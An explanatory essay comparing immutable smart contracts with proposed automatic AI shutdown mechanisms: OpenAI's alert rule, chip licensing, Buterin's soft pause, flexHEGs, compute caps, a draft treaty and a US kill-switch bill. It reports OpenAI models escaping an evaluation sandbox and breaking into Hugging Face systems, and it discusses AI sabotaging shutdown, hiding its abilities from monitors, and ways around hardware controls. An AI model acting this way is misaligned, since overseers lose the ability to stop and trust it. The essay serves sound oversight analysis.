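# What exploits of immutable smart contracts teach about precommitted automatic AI shutdown rules

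## How self-executing contracts work, and the parts of an automatic shutdown rule

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets or rights and runs exactly as written when someone calls it. An automatic shutdown rule halts or throttles an AI system, or the hardware it runs on, once a stated condition holds, without anyone making a new decision at that moment. Both are forms of precommitment, in which people bind themselves in advance so that a later change of mind has no effect. Smart contracts have run on public networks since 2015, and many hold large sums, which gives thieves a strong reason to find the programmers' mistakes. This makes smart contracts a good source of evidence about how precommitted rules fail.

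A few people want to use smart contracts to control AI directly. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a foundation that is building a blockchain for AI agents, proposes setting the limits on such agents in immutable smart contracts, whose code nobody can edit after deployment, not even the people who wrote it. But the comparison between smart contracts and shutdown rules holds even if no AI is put on a blockchain. Like the writers of smart contracts, whoever writes a shutdown rule has to decide in advance when it acts, what data it acts on and who may interfere with it.

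### Ledgers, transactions and code

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies, with no central record-keeper. The *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014), which set out the design of the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, describes such a ledger as a state plus a function that takes the current state and a transaction and returns either a new state or an error. If Alice has 50 dollars and sends Bob 20, the function returns their new balances. If she tries to send him 70 instead, it returns an error and the balances don't change. The nodes group transactions into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before it, which is a short fingerprint computed from that block's contents. Altering an old block changes its fingerprint and breaks the link to every block after it. To get the altered version accepted on Ethereum, an attacker would have to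 rebuild the later blocks and outweigh the rest of the network, originally in computing power and since 2022 in coins that operators put at stake.

To deploy a contract, a developer writes it in a language such as Solidity, compiles it into low-level bytecode and sends the bytecode to the network in a transaction, with a fee for the computation. The code then has its own address and balance. Anyone can call it by sending that address a transaction that names a function and supplies the inputs. Every node that validates the block runs the code and must get the same result, so switching off any one machine doesn't stop the program. The code runs only when it is called, or "poked" in the Ethereum whitepaper's term. A contract meant to pay out after 30 days therefore still needs somebody to send it a message once the 30 days are up.

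A contract's code is normally fixed because Ethereum's designers provided no instruction for editing it. Deployed code also depends on transactions inside blocks, which are hard to alter. According to *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024), this makes it difficult for developers to repair a faulty contract or add a feature to a sound one.

A transaction either completes whole or has no effect, apart from the fee. This follows from the design of the ledger, since the function returns a new state or an error and the nodes have no half-finished state to record. If the computation runs out of prepaid fees halfway through, every node discards all the changes made so far and keeps the sender's money for the work. Contracts can call other contracts inside the same transaction, so a programmer can string together a dozen trades that stand or fall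 together. (A programmer can also write the outer contract to carry on when an inner call fails, in which case only the inner part disappears.)

This all-or-nothing property makes possible the flash loan, which has no real equivalent in ordinary banking. The borrower takes money without collateral and repays it within the same transaction. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the borrower fails to repay with interest, the whole transaction reverts, leaving the ledger as if the loan had never happened. A person with almost no capital can therefore borrow everything in a lending pool for the length of one transaction.

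Contracts cannot look anything up outside the blockchain, because all nodes must agree on the result, including those that re-run the block years later, and a website might give each of them a different answer. An oracle is a source that supplies outside facts to code that cannot observe them. The whitepaper gives the example of a hedging contract that needs the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency. It suggests using a named party such as NASDAQ as the oracle to post the price on the ledger, but the whitepaper notes that somebody still has to trust that party.

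### Upgrade keys, timelocks and hard forks

Developers soon found ways to update contracts whose code cannot be changed. *ContractTrace* (2024) describes the usual method, the proxy pattern. Users call a proxy contract whose code never changes, and the proxy forwards each call to a second contract whose address it stores. An upgrade key is the power to replace that stored address, and an administrator usually holds it. Whoever holds the key can put entirely new code behind the address users already call.

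Most contracts on Ethereum are fixed, but a keyholder can change a minority of them, so users have to check which kind they are using. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined all 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022 and found that 14.2 percent were proxies. About a third of these allowed upgrades, and the rest forward calls to a fixed address. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, starting only from contracts that had called more than one outside piece of code. It counted 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and a sister network, of which only about 10 percent had ever changed their code.

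Some projects give the key to a group through a multisig account, which acts only when enough of its members sign, say four out of seven. Others give it to a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, in which holders of a tradable token vote on changes. Many of these add a timelock, a compulsory delay before an approved change takes effect, which gives users who dislike the change time to withdraw their money. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 large DAOs, half of which vote on the blockchain itself. Nine of those 24 had no delay, and the others had delays of between one and three days.

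Even a contract without any key runs on a network that people operate and can change. A hard fork is a change to a blockchain's own rules that its operators must adopt; if some refuse, the chain splits and each side continues with its own version. Ethereum and Ethereum Classic split this way after the 2016 theft from a contract called The DAO. Operators disagree about how far the ledger should be open to such changes. One respondent to the survey in *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) said a chain should be immutable, while another disclaimed any "absolute principle" on the matter.

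### Szabo's car and Lessig's slogan

The idea of smart contracts is two decades older than the technology. In *Smart Contracts* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". He wanted to reduce fraud, enforcement costs and the need for trusted middlemen. In *The Idea of Smart Contracts* (1997), he called the vending machine the primitive ancestor of smart contracts. It takes coins, gives out goods at the displayed price, and is safe enough as long as the till holds less than it would cost to break in.

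Szabo's main example is an automatic shutdown rule for a car bought with a bank loan. In his first design, the car's digital lock lets in only the owner. That would leave the bank unable to repossess the car, so he added a back door for the bank that opens only after a period of missed payments and closes permanently after the final payment. He also noted that it would be "rude to revoke operation of the car while it's doing 75" on the freeway, so the protocol needs exceptions for hardship and for what the car is doing at the time. Even when the borrower is months behind and the shutdown condition is met, stopping the car at that moment can be the wrong thing to do.

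The slogan "code is law" comes from Lessig's warning to civil-liberties activists that software constrains people online as effectively as statutes do. In a magazine column, *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) urged them to examine software as critically as they would an act of Congress. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), he insisted that "the code is not fixed" and that people choose what it does. Blockchain users have since given the phrase nearly the opposite meaning. In *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"*, Seneviratne (2024) uses "Code is Law" to describe an ethos in which a contract's content and operation are settled at deployment. Lessig's version applies to any shutdown rule, because somebody picks the threshold. The blockchain version adds a commitment that nobody may depart from the threshold later, and that commitment needs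 a separate argument.

### Automatic, immutable, unstoppable, irreversible

Definitions of smart contracts tend to combine several properties. A typical one, in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026), states in a single sentence that the code becomes immutable and can be triggered automatically. It helps to distinguish four properties. A rule is automatic if applying it requires no new decision. It is immutable if nobody can edit it, unstoppable if nobody can halt it once it has begun, and irreversible if nobody can undo its effects.

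A contract behind a proxy can also have a pause switch, usually a yes-or-no variable that sensitive functions check before they run. Seneviratne notes that Ethereum supplies no such control from outside the contract, so developers have to write it into the code. Such a contract is automatic because it applies its rule to every caller without discretion. It is not immutable or unstoppable, because the keyholder can replace the code and somebody can flip the switch, but payments it has already made are final. Removing the upgrade key and keeping the switch would make the contract immutable but still stoppable, because the power to pause is part of the code that nobody can edit.

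Some designs mix fixed and changeable parts more finely. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026), which proposes a way to place a binding claim on someone's digital assets, offers several templates. The strictest has no administrator and cannot be upgraded or self-destruct. In a middle version, the core logic is still fixed, but at least five of nine signers can change certain parameters after a delay of at least seven days, and the changes apply only to future claims. There is also an emergency power that freezes new claims and lets owners withdraw.

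Whether a process can be halted depends partly on how long it takes. A single transaction finishes before anyone could step in, but a six-hour auction, such as those Qin and colleagues describe at the lender MakerDAO, leaves plenty of time if the code gives somebody the power to halt it.

An override is any power to stop, reverse or amend a rule after it has been set. An automatic rule can leave all three powers in place, so a person can favour automatic shutdown of an AI system and still want every kind of override. Each of the other three properties removes one of these powers. The properties would also combine differently for AI than for smart contracts. Operators can usually switch halted chips back on, so the shutdown itself is reversible, unlike a completed sale on a blockchain, but they can't restore the hours of service that a hospital, for example, has lost.

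### The five parts, in a loan and in a shutdown rule

Any automatic shutdown rule has five parts: a condition, a measurement, decision code, a way to stop the system, and a way to amend the rule. Each has a counterpart in a lending contract, which is a good model because it is also designed to act before a danger arrives.

On a blockchain, a lender cannot take an anonymous borrower to court. The contract therefore requires collateral worth more than the loan, and if the price of the collateral falls too far, it allows outsiders called liquidators to repay some of the debt and take collateral at a discount. Aave, a large lending protocol, decides when this may happen by computing a "health factor" for each borrower. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) gives the formula for its third version:

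$$H = \frac{\sum_i \text{collateral}_i \times P_i \times LT_i}{\sum_j \text{debt}_j \times P_j}$$

Here $P$ is the oracle's price, and $LT$, the liquidation threshold, is the fraction of the collateral's value that counts toward $H$. Liquidators may act once $H$ drops below 1.

In a hypothetical loan, a borrower puts up 10 ether, worth 3,000 dollars each, with a threshold of 0.8, and borrows 20,000 dollars. The health factor is 30,000 times 0.8, divided by 20,000, or 1.2. When ether falls to 2,400 dollars, the health factor falls to 0.96. A liquidator then repays 10,000 dollars of the debt and, with a 5 percent bonus, receives 10,500 dollars' worth of ether, or about 4.4 coins. The borrower is left with about 5.6 coins and a debt of 10,000 dollars, which raises the health factor to 1.08.

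| Part | Lending contract | AI shutdown rule (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Health factor below 1 | Model scores above a set mark on a test of dangerous skills |
| Measurement | Price from an oracle | Score reported by an outside laboratory |
| Decision code | Function that computes the factor and compares it with 1 | Program that compares the score with the mark |
| Means of stopping | Liquidators repay debt and take collateral | Controller cuts power to the chips |
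| Route for amendment | Token vote, timelock, upgrade key; failing those, a hard fork | Board vote with a delay, or a change in the law |

The condition, or trigger, is always a stand-in for the danger. Lenders in the example lose money only if ether drops below 2,000 dollars, because the collateral then no longer covers the debt. The rule acts below 2,500 dollars, and the gap is a safety margin that somebody chose. A wider margin protects lenders better but also sells the collateral of more borrowers who would have recovered. For AI, the trigger is a much looser stand-in, because nobody has a formula that connects a test score to a catastrophe the way a price connects to an unpaid loan.

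The measurement can be wrong even when everything else works. In Aave, a feed run by the oracle network Chainlink sends the price through an oracle contract to the lending pool, and each update can immediately change which borrowers can be liquidated. If the feed in the example had shown 2,400 dollars while the market price was 3,000, the contract would have liquidated a sound borrower. This error is a false trip, meaning a shutdown when the danger is absent. The opposite error is a missed trip, where the danger is present and nothing happens. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) describes both errors in lending and argues that they plausibly cluster during stress, when manipulation is most profitable and network congestion delays price updates.

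The decision code is what the rule's writers typed to express the condition they meant, and the two are easy to confuse. If a programmer enters the threshold as 80 where the formula expects 0.8, the mistake is in the decision code, and debating whether 0.8 is a sensible threshold will not reveal it.

The means of stopping is only partly automatic, because the lending contract doesn't sell anything by itself. According to Aave's *Liquidations*, a page of its technical documentation, anyone can make the call that starts the sale once the factor is below 1, and the bonus gives them a reason to do so. In its instructions for the fourth version, Aave advises liquidators to go ahead only when the bonus exceeds the transaction fee. In practice the callers are specialised bots, as *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) reports, and there aren't that many of them. In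 a sample of 18,750 liquidations on Aave's third version, collected for *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026), the top five liquidators made 46 percent. The group may be growing, since Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, found that the number of active liquidators on Ethereum rose by a third between late 2024 and late 2026. Still, if no bot calls because fees have spiked or the network is jammed, the loan stays open. Qin and colleagues cite a case in which even professional bots at MakerDAO failed to keep up with prices during congestion. Engineers would call this a fail-open design, one that keeps running when a signal is missing, whereas a fail-closed design stops by default. The author of an AI shutdown rule has to choose between the two and decide who or what does the liquidators' job, since switching off a profitable system earns nobody a bonus unless the rule provides one.

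A self-executing rule can be amended whether or not it includes a procedure for doing so. Under Aave's explicit procedure, token holders vote, a proposal needs a margin of 80,000 votes to pass, and a separate authority can veto the result. Pahari and colleagues count nine Aave proposals that were cancelled after they had passed. A contract with no such procedure can still change if enough node operators agree to a hard fork, which is slow and may split the network. Similarly, if an AI shutdown rule were built into chips with no provision for updates, the owners could still replace the chips.

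## Automatic AI shutdown rules proposed or in use

Rules for shutting down AI range from an instruction to a company's staff to fuses that burn out inside a chip. Of the main examples, only the staff instruction, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, is in use. The rest are engineering designs, a draft treaty and a bill before the US Congress. None is equivalent to an immutable smart contract. In several, people still decide whether to stop, and the rule acts automatically only if they fail to decide. The closest match is a feature of one chip design that would let owners commit irrevocably to a rule for a fixed period.

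### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published that August, contains a new rule for severe alerts.

Under OpenAI's rule, automated monitors scan a model's tool use and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) for signs of deception, sabotage, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

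This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run. An engineer who is still unsure after half an hour has to stop it, whereas an ordinary alarm would let them keep watching. But the rule still relies on people to stop the run, and they may fail to meet that expectation. The rule also isn't especially fast. In the technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered. If both intervals ran to their full length, the models could continue for an hour.

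The rule is fail-open for now, because the run continues if nobody answers the page. OpenAI says it is building infrastructure to terminate evaluations when staff don't respond within a short time, and tools to halt every workload of a given type across the company. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An alert alone could then stop a run, and nobody would have half an hour to catch a false one, so the monitors' reliability would matter far more.

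Staff can override the rule by showing that the alert is false. After a pause, an authorized person can approve a restart, and OpenAI says it is clarifying who has that authority. A paused run can resume, though a terminated evaluation presumably has to start over. Management can also rewrite or abandon the rule, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. OpenAI's rule therefore differs greatly from an immutable smart contract. The autonomous version would be automatic, but the company could still edit it, halt it and reverse its effects.

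### Chips that stop when their licence runs out

Offline licensing builds the shutdown rule into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three components: a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that shuts the chip down or slows it once the quota is used up. The chip needs no live connection to the regulator, because its operator can fetch a new licence and load it by hand.

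*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed version. The regulator issues a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), and signs it with a secret key. The chip stores the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not forge them.

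When the chip starts up, it checks its memory for a licence with the right identity number, a valid signature and a serial number higher than any it has used. If it finds one, it records the licence as used, adds the allowance to its meter and counts down while it works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. Whenever it finds no valid licence, it does no computing until the operator supplies one. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in a little under six days.

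The chips stop when their licensed use runs out, whether or not there is any danger. The regulator has to judge the danger and respond by declining to renew the licence. Petrie suggests that regulators could withhold licences more broadly if very dangerous capabilities turned up in a leading AI system. If the regulator does nothing, the chips still stop, whereas a bad loan in the lending contract stays open unless a liquidator calls the contract.

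In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude that the only reliable way to shut down an AI chip remotely is to make it run on licences that expire, then withhold new ones. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block a stop signal, but blocking messages doesn't help an owner who needs a new licence. The shutdown isn't immediate, since chips keep running until they have used up the licences they already hold. Owners might stockpile licences to keep their chips running longer, and Petrie proposes that regulators ask for proof that the old ones are spent before they issue more.

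The regulator can undo a shutdown by issuing a licence. Petrie also considers requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them such as two thirds, so that a thief with one stolen key couldn't issue licences. The chip's manufacturer can replace the rule itself, because in this version the rule is part of the firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, and the chip accepts any newer firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Offline licensing therefore resembles an upgradeable smart contract: the chip applies its quota automatically, but the manufacturer's signing key works as an upgrade key.

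Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions, is a commercial precedent. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version for AI chips could be ready within a year, using security features that Nvidia's H100 chip already seemed to have, and that a sturdier hardware version would take two to four years. A year later, O'Gara and colleagues still described research on licensing AI hardware as being at an early stage.

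### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed a worldwide scheme along these lines. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for legal liability as the first way to restrain dangerous AI, and offers a "soft pause" in case something stronger proves necessary. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment, so that people have time to prepare. It would work as follows:

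1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware. Consumer devices don't get one.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign a permission to keep running. At least one of the three must have no military affiliation.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures. With three, the machine runs for another week. With two, it stops.
4. The signatures don't name a device, so the same three work for every machine. The bodies have no practical way to keep one data centre running while the others are off.
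5. As an option, the chip also requires a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures were published on a blockchain. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This would make it hard to pass signatures privately to a favoured operator.

The cut stops short of 100 percent because consumer hardware keeps working. Buterin counts this as an advantage, since nobody would have to put kill switches in laptops. He thinks a ten- to hundredfold cut could easily decide whether a runaway superintelligent AI wins a fast-moving fight against the people trying to stop it. He also prefers controls on hardware to rules based on training cost, which new methods have already begun to make obsolete. He expects the all-or-nothing signatures to hold up better than a law, because a government can easily exempt its own military from a shutdown law.

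The three bodies, not the hardware, judge danger, and the pause begins when any one of them doesn't sign. If nobody acts, all the equipped machines stop within about a week. A single missing signature stops everything, whereas a multisig account that needs four signatures out of seven can still function without three of its signers. This raises the question of what somebody could do by withholding a signature. The machines can restart once all three bodies sign again, but nobody gets back the lost year or two of computing.

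The soft pause is the proposal that borrows most openly from blockchains, but it is only partly like a smart contract. The automatic part only checks whether all three bodies have signed that week. This check would be immutable if manufacturers kept no way to update the trusted chip. Officials would still make the substantive decision themselves, because they are free to sign or not.

Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. The scheme also couldn't cut 90 percent of the world's computing power until machines with the trusted chip supplied 90 percent of it. For a related design, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the rest in frontier AI development, counting from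 when a manufacturer begins the work. If manufacturers waited to begin until dangerous AI ran on supercomputers, they might well finish at about the time it ran on laptops.

### Sealed chips and promises their owners cannot revoke

Petrie and Aarne's estimate comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A manufacturer would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions passing through. Petrie and colleagues designed it mainly for rival states that want to check each other's AI work without exposing their own secrets. The design includes two quite different ways to shut down a chip.

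One such rule covers tampering with the chip's enclosure. If somebody tries to break in, a detection system wipes all secret information, including the private key that signs the chip's reports about its own use. In a harsher setting, it also blows many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the chip. Both responses are automatic, with no human decision at the time. The designers keep the detection system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

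Petrie and Aarne say that an enclosure that shows visible signs of a break-in is enough for checking what a chip has done in the past, but that a promise about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip, since otherwise the owner could escape the promise by breaking the enclosure. This tamper response is automatic and, with blown fuses, irreversible. In those respects it closely resembles a smart contract. But an attack on the enclosure triggers it, regardless of whether the AI inside is dangerous, and it guards whatever rule the chip enforces. Because a false alarm would ruin an expensive chip, Petrie and Aarne make a low rate of false positives a design goal.

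The other way is for the guarantee processor to enforce a set of rules on the AI chip. The rules could cap the computing that goes into a model or require a licence of the kind described above. They could also require periodic tests of a model's abilities during training and block further training if the score passed a set threshold. This last rule is nearly the same as the invented example in the earlier table of a shutdown rule's five parts.

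These rules are designed to be updated, and the device's makers could give that power to its owner alone or to a quorum of states. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have approved it. An update could also change the approval requirement. The blockchain equivalent would be a proxy contract with a multisig key.

The updates also create a deadline, since the processor could require a new one every three months, for example, and block the chip if none arrived. A deadlock among the rule-makers would then stop the chips, unless the designers had included what Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset, a short list of computing that is always allowed, such as work on clusters too small to be dangerous. They compare it to a bill of rights because it limits what the licensing authority can do to owners. They also concede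 that it would be hard to force owners to update the ruleset, so, as with an immutable contract, nobody could reliably fix a bug or loophole in it later.

Of these proposals, the one most like an immutable smart contract is what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. An owner commits a set of chips to rules that apply automatically for a fixed length of time, during which even the owner cannot change or revoke them. The chips can prove to outsiders that the commitment exists, so two rival states could each bind themselves on condition that the other did the same. They could also promise to renew some time before the old commitment ran out, so that each would have warning if the other meant to quit. Unlike an ordinary immutable contract, the commitment has an end date, so the parties would have to live with a mistake for months or years, but not permanently.

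FlexHEGs are still only a design. Petrie and Aarne wanted them ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the second half of the decade. That looks optimistic given their own figures for chips with built-in controls, though they expect that components added to existing chips could be ready sooner.

### Caps on the size of a training run

A cap on computing is the simplest rule such hardware could enforce. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make it a main part of their "Compute Pause Button". The cap is set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a computation. They admit that this measures risk only indirectly, but they prefer it as a trigger to tests of dangerous abilities because such tests can miss dangers nobody anticipated, while computing is easy to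 count and becomes visible before a dangerous model exists.

Each secure processor would keep a running count of the operations used to produce its piece of the model and pass that count on in a digital receipt. Adding up the receipts from thousands of chips would give the total used to produce the finished model. If a run was about to exceed its limit, the hardware would halt it without a human decision, and the run would stay halted unless someone acted.

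An international or multilateral body would set the caps, certify the hardware and authorise firmware updates. Al Ramiah and colleagues want it to consult a panel of experts regularly, because better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability and would soon make any fixed cap out of date. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission revise its computing thresholds without a full parliamentary vote. If the body raised the cap, a developer who had saved the state of a halted run could presumably resume it. Because the governing body can change the cap but the chip's owner cannot, the cap resembles an upgradeable smart contract. The strongest version of the cap depends on flexHEG hardware that needs several more years of research.

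The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would cap the compute used to train AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Models already on the market in 2025 exceeded the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the limit.

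The treaty sets precise numerical thresholds but automates very little. It would confine any group of AI chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s to monitored facilities, where inspectors would check how the chips were being used. States would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and if necessary by disrupting the project. A forbidden run would go ahead if inspectors missed it or governments ignored it. Member states would also work on tamper-resistant controls inside chips, which might later automate some of the checking.

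An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds after it came into force. Scher and colleagues require only a small number of parties to approve a change so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Speed matters because, by an estimate they cite, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the limit two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, more than twice the figure for DeepSeek-R1. The draft also restricts research to slow this decline. The agreement is meant to last until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades, but its durability would depend on politics. Two governments could change the thresholds, so the treaty is far from an immutable smart contract.

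### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the leading US bill, would require companies to have an off-switch and would let an official decide when they must use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than 100 million dollars at US cloud prices, and if the company and its affiliates earned at least 500 million dollars from the system in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

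Such a company would have to be able to stop running the system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down altogether. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also lists the ability to throttle a system. The bill itself is a little weaker on throttling, which is one of the graduated responses that the Secretary must consider requiring. The Secretary must also consider a switch to a backup system and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

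The Secretary may order action after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least 100 million dollars of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
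- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Read literally, the last of these could cover a good deal of everyday misbehaviour by AI systems, so much would depend on the Secretary's judgement. Because the bill uses the word "may", the Secretary doesn't have to order anything even after an incident with ten deaths, and if the Secretary does nothing, the system keeps running.

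A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the bill treats the request as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. It must preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that it can switch the system back on if the Secretary or the court lifts the order. Violations of the act carry civil penalties of up to 2 million dollars a day, or up to 20 million dollars a day for its emergency provisions.

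The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the OpenAI incident began in such a test, with a model the company had not released. The incident therefore seems to fall outside the bill, which the sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. If passed, it would have almost nothing in common with a smart contract, because an official would decide case by case, a court could reverse the decision, and Congress could amend the law.

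### The designs compared

| Design | What trips it | Who or what decides | If nobody acts | Who can override it | Can the effect be undone? | How close to an immutable smart contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's thirty-minute rule | Severe alert from a monitor | Staff, who must pause unless they show the alert is false | Run continues; automatic termination is in development | Responders, management | Yes, by approving a restart | Far |
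| Offline licensing | Licensed quota runs out | Chip applies the quota; regulator decides on renewal | Chip stops or slows | Regulator, through a new licence; manufacturer, through new firmware | Yes, with a new licence | Partly: like an upgradeable contract |
| Soft pause | Any of three weekly signatures is missing | Three international bodies | All equipped machines stop | Only the three bodies together | Yes, once all three sign again | Partly: fixed check, human decision |
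| FlexHEG tamper response | Attempt to break into the enclosure | Detection system | Chip loses its keys or dies | Nobody | No, if the fuses blow | Close, but it guards another rule |
| FlexHEG binding commitment | Breach of the rules the owner chose | Guarantee processor | Rules apply until the term ends | Not the owner, during the term | Depends on the rules chosen | Closest |
| Cap in the Compute Pause Button | Training run about to exceed its FLOP limit | Hardware | Run stays halted | Governing body, by changing the cap or the firmware | Probably, if the cap rises | Partly: like an upgradeable contract |
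| Draft treaty | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Inspectors and governments | Forbidden run continues | Executive Council | Yes, by changing the threshold | Far |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary finds that a covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | System keeps running | Secretary, appeals court, Congress | Yes, since the company keeps the weights | Furthest |

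## The case for a rule nobody can override

Almost every design described so far leaves somebody with the power to cancel a shutdown. The argument for removing that power draws on economics, philosophy and a decade of blockchain politics. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. When a dangerous AI system appears, the people who would have to order its shutdown will have strong reasons not to, because of money, rivals and pressure from those who rely on the system.
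2. A promise to shut it down won't hold against those reasons if the same people can revise the promise.
3. People can judge the matter better beforehand, while stopping still costs them little.
4. Designers can put a rule where nobody can get at it later.

So whoever makes the rule should make it early and leave nobody able to override it.

The claim about judging beforehand is the most open to doubt. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks people don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. The other claims have better evidence, some of it from AI companies.

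### Money and rivals

OpenAI treats a model's skill at hacking as a danger, but it also sells that skill. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy on severe risks, enough of the same skill is grounds for halting development. A model tends to reach a threshold like this just when it has become most valuable. The framework's threshold for self-improvement has the same problem. A model can reach it by fully automating AI research, and a company that switched off such a model would give up an enormous lead.

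According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), where they also credited competition with driving progress. Executives benefit from saying they have no choice, so these statements deserve some skepticism. Still, nothing they said suggests that any of them expects to stop alone.

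### Schelling, Elster, and Kydland and Prescott

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why giving up a power can leave someone better off. A negotiator who can make concessions invites demands for them, so "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Investors, generals and hospital managers will lobby an official who can cancel an AI shutdown, but nobody gains by lobbying one who can't. The commitment only prevents this pressure if the people who would apply it know about the commitment and believe it. It can also lead to deadlock if two sides commit to incompatible demands.

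Schelling later applied the idea to people trying to control their own behaviour. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), he described a Denver clinic for cocaine addicts. A patient could write a letter confessing his drug use and leave it with the clinic, which tested him at random times and sent the letter if a test came back positive. A doctor might address his to the state medical board and ask it to revoke his licence. This is very close to an automatic shutdown rule. Drug use is the condition, a laboratory test measures it, and the clinic sends the letter without making a fresh decision. The clinic has to hold the letter because the patient would badly want it back after a relapse.

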